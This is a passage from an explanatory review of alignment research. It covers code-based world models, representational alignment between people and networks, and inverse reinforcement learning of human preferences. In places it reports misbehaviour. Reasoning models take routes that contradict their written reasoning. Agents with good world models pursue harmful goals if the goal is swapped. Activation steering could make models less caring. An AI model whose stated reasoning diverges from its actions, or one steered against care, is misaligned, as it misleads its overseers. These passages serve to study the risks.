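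3. The system turns each recorded move into a set of tests. When the program fails one, the language model receives the error message and revises the code. The system keeps several versions and tends to revise those that pass many tests or have had few revisions.
4. When the program passes every test, or the budget runs out, a standard search algorithm uses it to plan, running 1,000 simulations before each move.

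In card games, a player can't see the other hands, so the language model also writes a function that guesses the hidden cards. The system then checks whether each guess would have produced what the player saw.

In nine of ten games, the resulting agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that chose its moves directly. The researchers had invented four of the ten so that the language model couldn't already know them. In the five games without hidden information, the agent played about as well as the same search algorithm using the true rules. Its clearest failure was gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring procedure. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still failed about a fifth of its tests. The agent was competitive in that game only because Gemini played it very poorly.

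One reason to write a world model as a program, rather than have a language model predict each next state, is that small errors accumulate. A predictor that gets each step wrong with probability ε has about a (1 − ε)ᵗ chance of getting every step of a t-step plan right. At one error in twenty, that is 36% for twenty steps. A correct program stays correct however long the plan. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small simulated worlds, including a hospital queue and a software project. Programs written from the rules were exact in all 24 twenty-step simulations, while the same language model predicting one step at a time was exact in none. The model was small enough to run on a laptop, and a stronger one would presumably accumulate errors more slowly.

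Those programs came from rules that a person had already written down. When Schwoebel and colleagues withheld the rules for one of the worlds and supplied only recordings of random actions, the language model's programs got 43% of the test cases right, compared with 100% from the written rules. Two larger models did no better. The recordings rarely showed the situations in which an important rule mattered, so a more capable model could not have learned the rule from them. In a related test, a learner that chose its own actions identified the hidden rule in 11.2 steps on average, while one that watched random actions needed 14.7 and did not identify two of the five rules. Planning experiments, as EMPA does, is therefore also useful for an agent that writes code.

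### When the agent can't see everything

A household robot can't see into a closed dishwasher, so it has to plan with a belief about what is inside. Adding this to a Markov decision process gives a partially observable one, or POMDP. It has an observation function, O(s′, a, o), which is the probability of seeing o after action a has led to state s′. If Q is the agent's belief, a probability for each possible state, then its new belief is

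Q′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) Q(s)

The sum predicts how likely each state is now, given what the agent believed before. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that would explain what the agent now observes. If the robot thinks the dishwasher is probably empty but hears crockery rattle as it opens the door, it shifts its belief towards "full".

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pinductor, a system that writes all these functions as code without seeing the hidden state. A language model writes candidate programs from a task description, a code format and ten demonstrations. Pinductor runs many guesses about the hidden state through each program and gives more weight to those whose predicted observations are close to the real ones. It scores each program by how well it explains the demonstrations,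 then sends the worst mismatches back to the language model, which revises the code.

The table gives the share of episodes won on five small grid tasks. POMDP Coder is a similar system but has access to the hidden states while learning. DreamerV3 is a deep RL agent with a neural world model. It had the same demonstrations as the other two systems, but 1,000 practice episodes instead of three.

| Task | Pinductor | One attempt by the language model, no revision | POMDP Coder | DreamerV3 |
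|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 100% | 30% | 100% | 95% |
| Corners | 83% | 14% | 80% | 97% |
| Lava | 83% | 8% | 90% | 39% |
| Unlock | 53% | 11% | 70% | 87% |
| Four rooms | 80% | 5% | 60% | 91% |

Pinductor performed about as well as a system that had more information, with about 330 times less practice than DreamerV3. The second column shows that the language model's first guess was usually poor and that much of Pinductor's performance came from checking that guess against observations.

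The language model's prior also mattered, since performance dropped when Six and colleagues replaced meaningful names with uninformative labels. Even with those labels, the model's output mentioned MiniGrid, the public collection the tasks come from, in 48 of 50 runs. This doesn't prove that the model relied on prior knowledge of the benchmark, but a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have such knowledge to draw on.

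Because the world models were programs, the researchers could compare them with the true rules in every possible situation. In a block-stacking task with 423,360 combinations of state and action, they found just one kind of error. When told to move past the edge of the row, the gripper reappeared at the far end in some programs instead of staying put. None of the 780 demonstration steps included a move past the edge. Episodes that used a correct program earned an average return of 0.257, almost the same as with the true rules, while those with a faulty program earned exactly zero. Further practice didn't reliably help. It introduced the error into three runs that had started with a correct program, and only one of them recovered.

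The lava task had a similar error that did almost no harm. Stepping into lava ends the episode, but half of the final programs treated the step as impossible. Either way, the agent had no reason to step there, so it behaved well. But a harmless error can become dangerous if a builder changes the agent's goal and keeps the model. For example, a household robot whose model treats spilling soup on a child as impossible may do fine while it is wiping counters. If its owner then asks it to carry soup past the child, it will have no reason to take care.

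### Priors absorbed from human language

Pinductor worked partly because language models already know a lot about how people describe the world. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*, had earlier tried to transfer such knowledge to agents deliberately. People have words for lines, shapes and letters but not for most arrangements of dots, so their descriptions favour the patterns they notice. The researchers collected descriptions from people and trained agents on them alongside the task, which gave the agents more human-like biases. Training on programs had the same effect, particularly when the programs could use a library of reusable concepts. It remained unclear whether this would work in realistic settings.

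A year later, *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) combined language with code. Its learner considered hypotheses in English and translated each into Python to test it against examples. The prior probability of a program was then

P(program) = Σ P(sentence) × P(program | sentence)

with the sum running over English sentences. A program that corresponds to something people would naturally say gets a high prior. The researchers adjusted this prior to fit people's actual judgements, and concluded that a language model by itself was not good at this sort of reasoning. Reasoning models have since changed that.

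*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) provides the most direct comparison between reasoning models, EMPA, deep RL agents and people. The researchers used recordings of 32 adults who had learned VGDL games inside a brain scanner. Each person played one of two sets of six games, with nine levels per game. The researchers count these as twelve games, although five appeared in both sets. Eight reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families then played from text that identified objects only by colour and position. The models also had some general hints about such games and could reread their earlier reasoning.

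For each level, the researchers counted the steps a player needed for a first win. They measured how far each agent's distribution of step counts was from the human one, on a logarithmic scale where zero means identical. The closest reasoning model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, had a distance of 0.28, compared with 0.49 for EMPA and more than 3 for the two deep RL agents. Seven of the eight reasoning models were closer to people than EMPA, even though EMPA had the language of the games built in.

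Discovery times cover only the levels that a player won. People solved 75% of levels, EMPA 64% and DDQN 28%, while the reasoning models ranged from 11% to 65%. These rates are only roughly comparable, because people moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, and the models had to win twice in a row. Models with more human-like discovery times didn't always solve more levels. DeepSeek V4-Flash had the least human-like discovery times of the eight, at 0.65, but solved 59% of levels, more than all but one of the others. Newer models are much better at learning unfamiliar games, as their ARC-AGI-3 scores show.

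When the researchers turned off the written reasoning, the best solver fell from 65% to 18%. Its notes show it forming and testing hypotheses much as a person might. In one game, it worked out which square it controlled by moving up and seeing which one moved. The notes also show that human language brings human associations with it. After dying on contact with an object labelled "GOLD", the model remarked that gold might have been treasure.

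After a first win, though, people changed their behaviour more than the reasoning models did. People's later wins on the same level took a median of 32 steps and EMPA's took 34, while the reasoning models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. The main reason was that the reasoning models often repeated their first winning route exactly, detours included. For example, a model that had gone to a locked door before getting the key might go to the door first again. Some did this even after describing the shorter route in their reasoning. The habit was weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in DeepSeek's. A household robot with the same habit might visit the fridge before clearing the table every night because it happened to do so the first time.

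Botos and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal activity could predict brain activity, using scans from 21 of the participants. They fed each model descriptions of what a participant had seen and fitted a regression from the model's activity to the brain signal. In visual areas, the strongest models' predictions correlated with the real signal at about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best deep RL agent's stayed below 0.015. The reasoning models were ahead by about a factor of ten across the brain regions tested. An encoding of EMPA's theories also did poorly, but it left out EMPA's exploration and planning.

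The models resembled the brain in how they represented the scene in front of them, but these correlations don't show that they learn or plan as the brain does. The models weren't playing or reasoning when the researchers recorded their activity, and giving them hints or shortening the record of earlier events made little difference. The model that best predicted brain activity also wasn't the one that played most like a human.

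### Reading, correcting and trusting the model

For alignment, a world model has to do more than help the agent perform well. The agent's owner, or at least its builder, should be able to find out what the agent expects to happen, correct those expectations when they're wrong, and judge when to rely on them.

EMPA's theories are the easiest to read because each is a short list of kinds, contacts and endings. Python is also readable to people who know it, but a program for a whole kitchen would be very long, and a clear name can hide a bad definition. For example, a variable called "finished_eating" might only record whether the fork is on the plate. A reasoning model may have no separate world model to read. Its written reasoning helps somewhat, but it is not a reliable guide to what the agent will do, as shown by the models that described a short route and then took the long one.

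Both kinds of explicit model also need someone or something to turn the scene into symbols. EMPA received its objects ready-made, and Schwoebel and colleagues limit their claims to worlds that people can describe with named variables. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that an exact check against recordings requires a program that can reconstruct the starting state and redraw what the agent saw. This is feasible for a grid of coloured cells but not for a kitchen camera, because two pictures of the same plate never match exactly. So a person could read every rule in the robot's program and still miss that its vision system has labelled the passport as rubbish.

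A mistake is easiest to correct when it has a definite location. A programmer could repair the faulty gripper in Six and colleagues' experiment by changing one rule, without retraining anything. She should also add a test for that rule, since further learning might bring the mistake back. Most owners aren't programmers and would rather tell the robot that the blue bowl isn't microwave-safe. *Language-Guided World Models* (2024) took a step towards this with neural world models that people can adapt through ordinary language. Its researchers acknowledged that performance was lacking and that their grid worlds were far simpler than reality. Today's reasoning models take spoken or written corrections easily, but the owner can't look up the changed rule or see what else the correction affected.

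Trust is harder to establish, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, demonstrated this with a small board game that had a special tiebreak rule. The rule decided only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. A program without the rule passed 100% of its checks against random games. An agent that planned with it then scored 0.404 against an opponent with the true rules, where an even match would have given 0.495. Aguilar Martín's formula for the expected harm is

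danger = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)ᴺ

where r is the chance that a random game reveals the rule and N is the number of games checked. With r at 2.5%, twenty games would miss the rule 60% of the time and a hundred would miss it 8% of the time. For the household robot, the missing rule might be that tall stacks of plates fall over. A robot that moves at random almost never builds a tall stack, but a robot that is good at clearing tables will want to.

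More examples didn't solve the problem in these experiments; written rules helped more. The language models, from the GPT-5.4 family, translated rules they were given but never inferred the missing one, even from examples chosen to reveal it. Zeng and colleagues' agents did infer the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games, so this limit doesn't apply to every system that writes code. Better-chosen tests can also help. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, a faulty program passed a check against 2,000 random games but failed when a competent player's game replaced one of them. Schwoebel and colleagues' checks have a similar limit, since they establish only that a program runs and respects the constraints its builder declared. With a weak language model, the checks accepted every program, though none was entirely correct.

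People might instead trust a reasoning model because it behaves like a person, and they are used to predicting people. *Reason to Play* gives this only modest support. A model with discovery times similar to a person's may still make different mistakes, and the mistakes are mainly what an owner needs to predict. A builder can combine the approaches by letting a language model propose the rules and keeping them as code that people can read and test. This makes most sense for the things in the kitchen that can hurt someone, such as heat, blades and heavy pans.

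Even a perfect world model would not determine the agent's goal. The researchers gave every agent in these experiments the goal of winning. Tsividis and colleagues point out that EMPA's design makes it easy to substitute another goal, such as losing as quickly as possible. EMPA would then use the same human-like theory and careful experiments to reach the deadly objects it had previously avoided, so playing like a person is no evidence that an agent wants what people want.

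## Making the agent's concepts match people's concepts

A world model can predict everything in a household correctly and still group objects differently from the owner. Suppose a robot has to clear out a cupboard containing an heirloom blanket, a photo album and a cleaning rag. The owner groups the blanket with the album because both are keepsakes, but a robot that goes by texture groups it with the rag. The difference matters as soon as she corrects the robot about one of these objects, because a learner applies each correction to things it treats as similar. Representational alignment is the degree to which two minds or systems judge the same things to be alike.

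### Measuring the match

Nobody can put a person's concept of a blanket next to a network's, since one is somewhere in a brain and the other is a list of numbers. Researchers compare judgements of similarity instead, because they can get those from both. The survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, connects this to older work in psychology that turned such judgements into maps, with similar things close together. The usual procedure has three steps:

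1. People rate how alike the items in each pair are, and the researchers average the ratings.
2. The researchers get the system's ratings for the same pairs. They can ask a language model outright, or they can take a network's embedding of each item (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) and calculate how close two embeddings are.
3. They correlate the two sets of ratings, often with Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the pairs.

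If there are m pairs without ties, and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [m(m² − 1)]

Here are some invented ratings for the cupboard:

| Pair | People's rating | System's rating | People's rank | System's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket and album | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Blanket and rag | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rag and album | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

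The correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Suppose the owner tells the robot that throwing out the blanket carries a penalty of 10, and the robot has to throw out either the album or the rag. It estimates each item's penalty by multiplying 10 by the item's similarity to the blanket. With people's concepts, the penalty is 8 for the album and 3 for the rag, so the robot throws out the rag. With the system's concepts, the penalty is 2 for the album and 9 for the rag, so it throws out the album.

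A correlation of 0.5 doesn't always lead to that mistake. A system that rated the three pairs 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 would also have a correlation of 0.5, but it would put the album at 8 and the rag at 1 and keep the album. The correlation doesn't show which pairs are wrong, and after a lesson about the blanket, only the pairs that include the blanket matter.

The score has other weaknesses. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that two systems can score high even if they match on only some features. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) found that, in simple linear networks, similarity tables reliably track what a network computes only under constraints that force a single table. Humanlike answers don't guarantee a good match either. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), language models came fairly close to people's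 ratings of individual sentences but matched the pattern of similarities between sentences much less well.

### Learning values from human-like similarities

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, ran what amounts to a larger version of the cupboard test. They wanted a robot that receives a penalty for stealing sweets to avoid similar wrongs without having to try each one. In their theoretical analysis, the agent estimates the values of new actions with

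v̂ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ v

Here v lists the values the agent has already learned, K* holds the similarities between new and familiar actions, and K holds the similarities among the familiar ones. With one familiar action, the formula reduces to similarity times value, as with the blanket. With several, K⁻¹ gives less weight to familiar actions that are similar to each other. Suppose the owner also sets a penalty of 10 for throwing away a christening gown, and the gown and the blanket each have a similarity of 0.8 to the album. The estimated penalty for the album is then 16 / (1 + c), where c is the similarity between the gown and the blanket. That is 8.4 if c is 0.9 and 12.3 if c is 0.3. Under some simplifying assumptions, Wynn and colleagues showed that errors in K* do more harm than equal errors in K.

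They first tested this in simulation. Each of 50 actions had a moral score between −3 and 3. At every step the agent chose from ten of them and received a noisy version of the chosen action's score. A perfectly aligned agent had a similarity table calculated from the true scores. To reduce alignment, the researchers replaced the scores of up to 50 actions with random ones before calculating the table. Over more than 2,300 runs with three learning methods, better-aligned agents learned faster and took fewer immoral actions. Depending on the method, alignment correlated at −0.61 to −0.74 with learning time and at −0.70 to −0.80 with the number of immoral actions. Badly misaligned agents did worse than a baseline that used no similarities. The simulation favored the theory, though, because the best table was calculated directly from the scores the agent had to learn.

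The next experiment used real judgements of 50 actions, including stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay for a taxi ride, and asking a police officer for directions. Two hundred people rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs, and another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, with 20 people for each quality. The researchers took similarity tables from 20 language and embedding models, whose alignment with people ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Each agent used one of these tables and learned from 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. A choice counted as bad if people had scored the action below 50.

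The table gives the correlation between alignment and each result. If human-like similarities help, the reward columns should be positive and the bad-choice columns negative.

| What the agent had to learn | Reward while learning | Bad choices while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
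| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Alignment helped with new actions for every quality except difficulty, which the researchers suspect depends too much on the individual. As the theory predicted, the similarities between familiar and new actions mattered most. For morality, alignment on those similarities alone correlated at 0.77 with reward on new actions.

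The evidence about safety during learning is weaker. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, better-aligned agents made more bad choices while they learned. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices were only just below the cut-off, and that these agents made far fewer severely bad ones. In a kitchen, it would be worth accepting more minor mistakes to avoid severe ones, but the study's own count of harmful choices doesn't support the safety claim for these four values.

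Two further tests make it more likely that similarity itself was responsible. When the researchers gradually shifted each model's table towards the human one, every model performed better. They also built a table that compared actions by the length of their descriptions. Agents that used this table to learn morality made 594 bad choices in 1,000 steps, against 38 with the human table. When the reward was description length, the length table did better during learning, so human-like similarities don't help with every task.

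Finally, nine language models, including GPT-4, chose actions directly after reading a list of past choices and rewards. Most averaged less than one immoral choice per run, and the worst averaged 2.9. Representational alignment still correlated with reward (0.10) and immoral choices (−0.16), but only weakly. The researchers attribute the near-perfect behaviour to the models' extensive training on human preferences. They call such alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning values. It may not always be necessary either, since GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated with people's at only 0.40.

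Developers now train values into language models directly, and training a model on one value can change how it scores on others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained copies of four open models on 49 values, one at a time, and tested each copy on 66. They measured how much of the gap to a perfect score of 1 the training closed, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 counted as a quarter. The similarity between two values in the model's internal activity predicted how much training on one would improve the other, with a correlation of 0.45. For similarity between the values' written descriptions, the correlation was only 0.05. A developer who thinks two values sound alike therefore can't assume that teaching one will teach the other. A separate network, rather than people, judged how alike the descriptions were, so the study doesn't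 test human concepts directly.

### When a middling match is worse than a poor one

One might expect every step towards human concepts to help a little. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found a U-shape instead. Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of examples, and they analysed it as a conversation between a teacher and a student. The teacher describes a new object through comparisons, such as "closer to the album than to the rag". If the student's concepts reverse each comparison with probability ε, the share of the information that gets through is

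C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the student needs 1/C times as many comparisons. With ε at 0.1, that is about 1.9 times as many. With ε at 0.5, no number of comparisons is enough. But with ε at 0.9, it is 1.9 again, because a student who is nearly always wrong can reverse everything the teacher says.

The researchers then compared 491 image-recognition networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The networks most like people learned best from few examples, and the least human-like did better than those in the middle. The same pattern appeared when the networks had to recognise unusual images:

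| Images to recognise | Five most aligned networks | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Groups of five are small, and the reason for the U-shape is less certain than the pattern. The student in the theory reverses people's judgements, but a network with low alignment may instead have a good way of organising images that differs from people's. All the networks in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so how that family was built or trained may partly explain why networks with low alignment did well. Alignment also predicted less when the new images were unlike those used to measure it. The effect was much smaller for handwritten digits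 than for photographs of objects.

Wynn and colleagues found no such U-shape, probably because their agents had to use the similarity table as it was, whereas the image networks got a new classifier that could pick out any useful features. For systems like the image networks, making concepts only partly human-like could do more harm than good, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that it may be better not to try when a close match isn't achievable.

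### Training on human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues describe AligNet, the most developed method for bringing networks' concepts closer to people's, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They had noticed that image networks are good at fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, but poor at broad ones. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the networks picked the cat because of superficial features such as texture and background colour.

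The training data are odd-one-out choices like that one. For three items, the method turns similarities S into a probability that items i and j are the closest pair:

P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [sum of exp(S) over the three pairs]

The training then reduces the gap between the human probabilities p and the network's probabilities q, measured as Σ p log(p/q). In the cupboard example, people's ratings give a probability of 0.48 that the blanket and the album are the closest pair, while the texture-based system's give 0.26. Over all three pairs, the gap is 0.13. Training would adjust the system until the gap was close to zero.

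People have made millions of such choices, but about only a couple of thousand images. A large network trained directly on so few would fit them too closely and forget much of what it knew. Muttenthaler and colleagues got round this in three steps:

1. They froze a strong image network and trained only a small layer on top of it to match the human choices. This became the teacher.
2. The teacher sorted a much larger image collection into clusters and made millions of simulated human choices, typically about two images from one cluster and one from another.
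3. Other networks, the students, trained on these simulated choices, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

To test the students, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people. Each figure below is the percentage of choices that matched the choice most people made. Guessing would give 33%.

| Kind of comparison | Networks before training | After training | An individual person |
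|---|---|---|---|
| Between very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across the edge of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The student models beat individual people on the broad comparisons because individuals often disagree with the majority. The models also became less certain about the choices that people took longer to make. Learning from a single example improved in 32 of 40 tests. In a later comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that nine AligNet models predicted people's choices 57.9% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the original models.

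Similar training works on language models, though the form of the data matters. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) reports that training on human ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses reorganised a model's concepts, while training in a question-and-answer format mostly reinforced the concepts it already had.

None of this would necessarily save the album. AligNet learns from pictures of objects, and a picture of a blanket doesn't show that the owner's grandmother made it.

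### Whose similarities, and for what purpose

People's concepts differ, so an agent has no single set to match. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. When the same question came up twice, people gave the same answer 88% of the time, but two people chosen at random agreed only about half the time. From the answers, the researchers estimated that the population holds at least ten to thirty versions of each common concept. People were mostly unaware of this and overestimated how many others would agree with them.

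Wynn and colleagues, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, and Muttenthaler and colleagues all compared systems with pooled judgements, which may not match those of any actual person. This can be a serious problem in a household, where a visitor would sensibly group the blanket with the rag but the robot needs the owner's view. She is unlikely to judge every pair of objects, because 200 objects make 19,900 pairs. The robot would have to start from average concepts and ask her about the few things where a mistake would be serious. Even then, the match might not last, because the robot's concepts may change as it learns.

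The same person's judgements also change with the purpose. If the owner is packing china for a move, the blanket and the rag really are alike, because either will stop a plate from breaking. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built this into the measure of similarity:

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

The x's are the two items' embeddings, and A_c is a set of weights that depends on the context c. Suppose each object has just two features, softness and sentimental value. For packing china, A_c would put the weight on softness and bring the blanket close to the rag. For clearing out a cupboard, it would put the weight on sentimental value and bring the blanket close to the album.

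In one example from Born and colleagues, the items are a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model with fixed similarities groups the horse and cart with the canoe, as vehicles. When people see the three beside a picture of a deer, they group the horse and cart with the dog, and so does the context-sensitive model. Across the test, using context improved accuracy by up to 15%, even for networks already trained with AligNet. The context was always another picture. The researchers leave the use of goals and motives as context to future work, but a robot deciding what to throw away would need those most.

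### Sharing concepts without sharing values

An agent could have the same concepts as the owner and still not care about her keepsakes. In the formula that Wynn and colleagues used, reversing the sign of every value in v reverses the sign of every estimate without changing the similarities. If training gave the robot 10 points for destroying the blanket, human-like concepts would lead it to expect 8 points for destroying the album and only 3 for the rag. It would therefore destroy the album next, while a robot with the texture-based concepts would destroy the rag. Better concepts help an agent generalise more accurately from whatever it has learned to value, including things its owner would hate.

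Language models provide some evidence that a system can have humanlike moral concepts without behaving morally. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, using a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of these concerns, they found a direction in the model's internal activity by subtracting its average on other scenarios from its average on relevant ones. They checked these directions against online posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The models separated the concerns much as people do, even before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

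The researchers then added a positive or negative multiple of one of these directions to a model's internal activity while it was working, which shifted its moral judgements predictably. A builder could use the direction for care to make a model's answers more caring, but someone else could use it to make them less caring.

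## Inferring what people want by modelling how they think

A robot that shares its owner's concepts still has to learn what she values. She probably hasn't listed her values, so the robot can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to look for a reward function that would explain her behavior.

### From behaviour to reward

Let ζ (zeta) be the record of what the owner did, as a sequence of states and actions. Bayesian IRL gives each candidate reward function R the probability

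P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

P(R) is how plausible R was beforehand, and P(ζ | R) is how likely she would have been to act this way if R were what she wanted. To calculate the second term, the robot needs an assumption about how people turn wants into actions. The usual assumption is that they are noisily rational, which means that they make mistakes but take better actions more often:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β U_R(s, a))

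Here U_R(s, a) is the total discounted reward she could expect after taking action a in state s, if R were her reward function. The rationality parameter, β, determines how reliably she picks the best action. When β is zero she acts at random, and when it is very large she almost never makes a mistake. Multiplying these probabilities over all her actions gives P(ζ | R).

Suppose the robot considers two reward functions, one in which tea is worth 2 and coffee 1, and another with the values reversed. If β is 1, a tea lover will choose tea with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73, and a coffee lover will choose it with probability 0.27. If the robot starts at even odds, seeing her choose tea once raises its probability that she prefers tea to 0.73, and seeing it three times raises it to 0.95. If β is 5, one cup raises it to 0.99. If β is 0, the robot learns nothing however much tea she drinks.

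The formula treats every mistake as random, and random mistakes tend to cancel out, but people's mistakes often don't. Suppose the owner wants her leftovers in the fridge but forgets to put them there every night, and the robot treats leaving them out as three times as likely if she wants them left out. After ten nights, the robot puts the odds that she wants them left out at 59,049 to one, so watching her for longer makes it more confident of the wrong answer. Changing β doesn't solve the problem, because β only controls how many mistakes the robot expects, not which ones.

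An observer who assumes people are noisily rational also misjudges what biased or uninformed people want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Rane and colleagues mention people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. The observer would conclude that the smoker wants to smoke and that the others don't want the money.

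### Temptation and unfinished plans

One fix is to describe people's mistakes and have the robot infer those as well. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d days away by 1 / (1 + kd), where k is how steeply the person discounts the future. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which feels like only $55. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

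A naive person doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated one plans around it. In one of the paper's examples, someone takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. This is a poor route for a doughnut lover, because another branch was closer to where she started. Under the model, she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the shop when she passes it. A sophisticated person with the same tastes would take a longer route that avoids the shop.

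The model infers a person's tastes, beliefs, discounting and randomness together. After observing three walks, two of which ended at the doughnut shop, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A version without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% chose the café, which the researchers count as agreement with the model, though it barely differs from an even split. Better evidence comes from 120 people who rated explanations of a single walk. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or avoiding it, but they had already seen the walker choose the café twice. Without that background, people more often explained the walks by false beliefs or ordinary preferences.

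People also fail because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models the randomness in a person's planning instead of in her actions. The simulated person searches ahead until she uses up her search budget, carries out the best partial plan she has found, and then plans again. Suppose the owner uses the last of the butter to grease a cake tin and then has none for the batter. An observer who assumes that she thought the whole recipe through will take this as evidence that she didn't want a cake, whereas one who knows that she plans only a step or two ahead will take the greased tin as good evidence that she did.

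The researchers' inference method tracks many guesses about the person's goal and plan. It extends a guessed plan only when the person's actions reach the end of it, and drops guesses that predict those actions badly. It can be much faster because it doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every possible goal in advance. In a puzzle with keys, doors and gems, it took 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

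The method's guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of human observers on ten attempts at this puzzle, six of which were inefficient or failed. A version of Bayesian IRL that was given every attempt in advance reached only 0.51. This was a pilot with eight observers, so the exact figures could easily change. The researchers also tried the method on attempts by five real players. Three-quarters of the way through, it identified the right goal 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% in a word puzzle. It chose among only three goals in the first and five in the second, far fewer than a person has in a kitchen.

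### Things that people leave out of the picture

Someone can plan carefully and still go wrong because her picture of the situation is incomplete. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call this simplified picture a construal. They propose that people choose construals by weighing usefulness against effort:

value of construal c = U(π_c) − |c|

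Here π_c is the plan she would make if c were the whole truth, U(π_c) is how well that plan would go in the real world, and |c| is the number of things she has to keep in mind. Suppose the owner is carrying soup past a cat and a houseplant, and only the cat is in her way. A safe trip is worth 10, and tripping over the cat reduces this to 2. Thinking about the cat alone is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 8 for thinking about both and 2 for thinking about neither, so she should think about the cat and ignore the plant.

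To test the theory, the researchers had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then say how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported being more aware of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include. In a later experiment, some of the important obstacles were far from the best route, and the theory still predicted which ones people remembered.

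A robot watching her therefore has to infer what she noticed as well as what she wanted. If T is how the world works and T̃ (T-tilde) is how she pictured it, the calculation that Rane and colleagues proposed in 2023 is

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The likelihood now depends on which plan would be best if the world worked as she believes it does. Standard IRL is the special case where the robot assumes T̃ = T.

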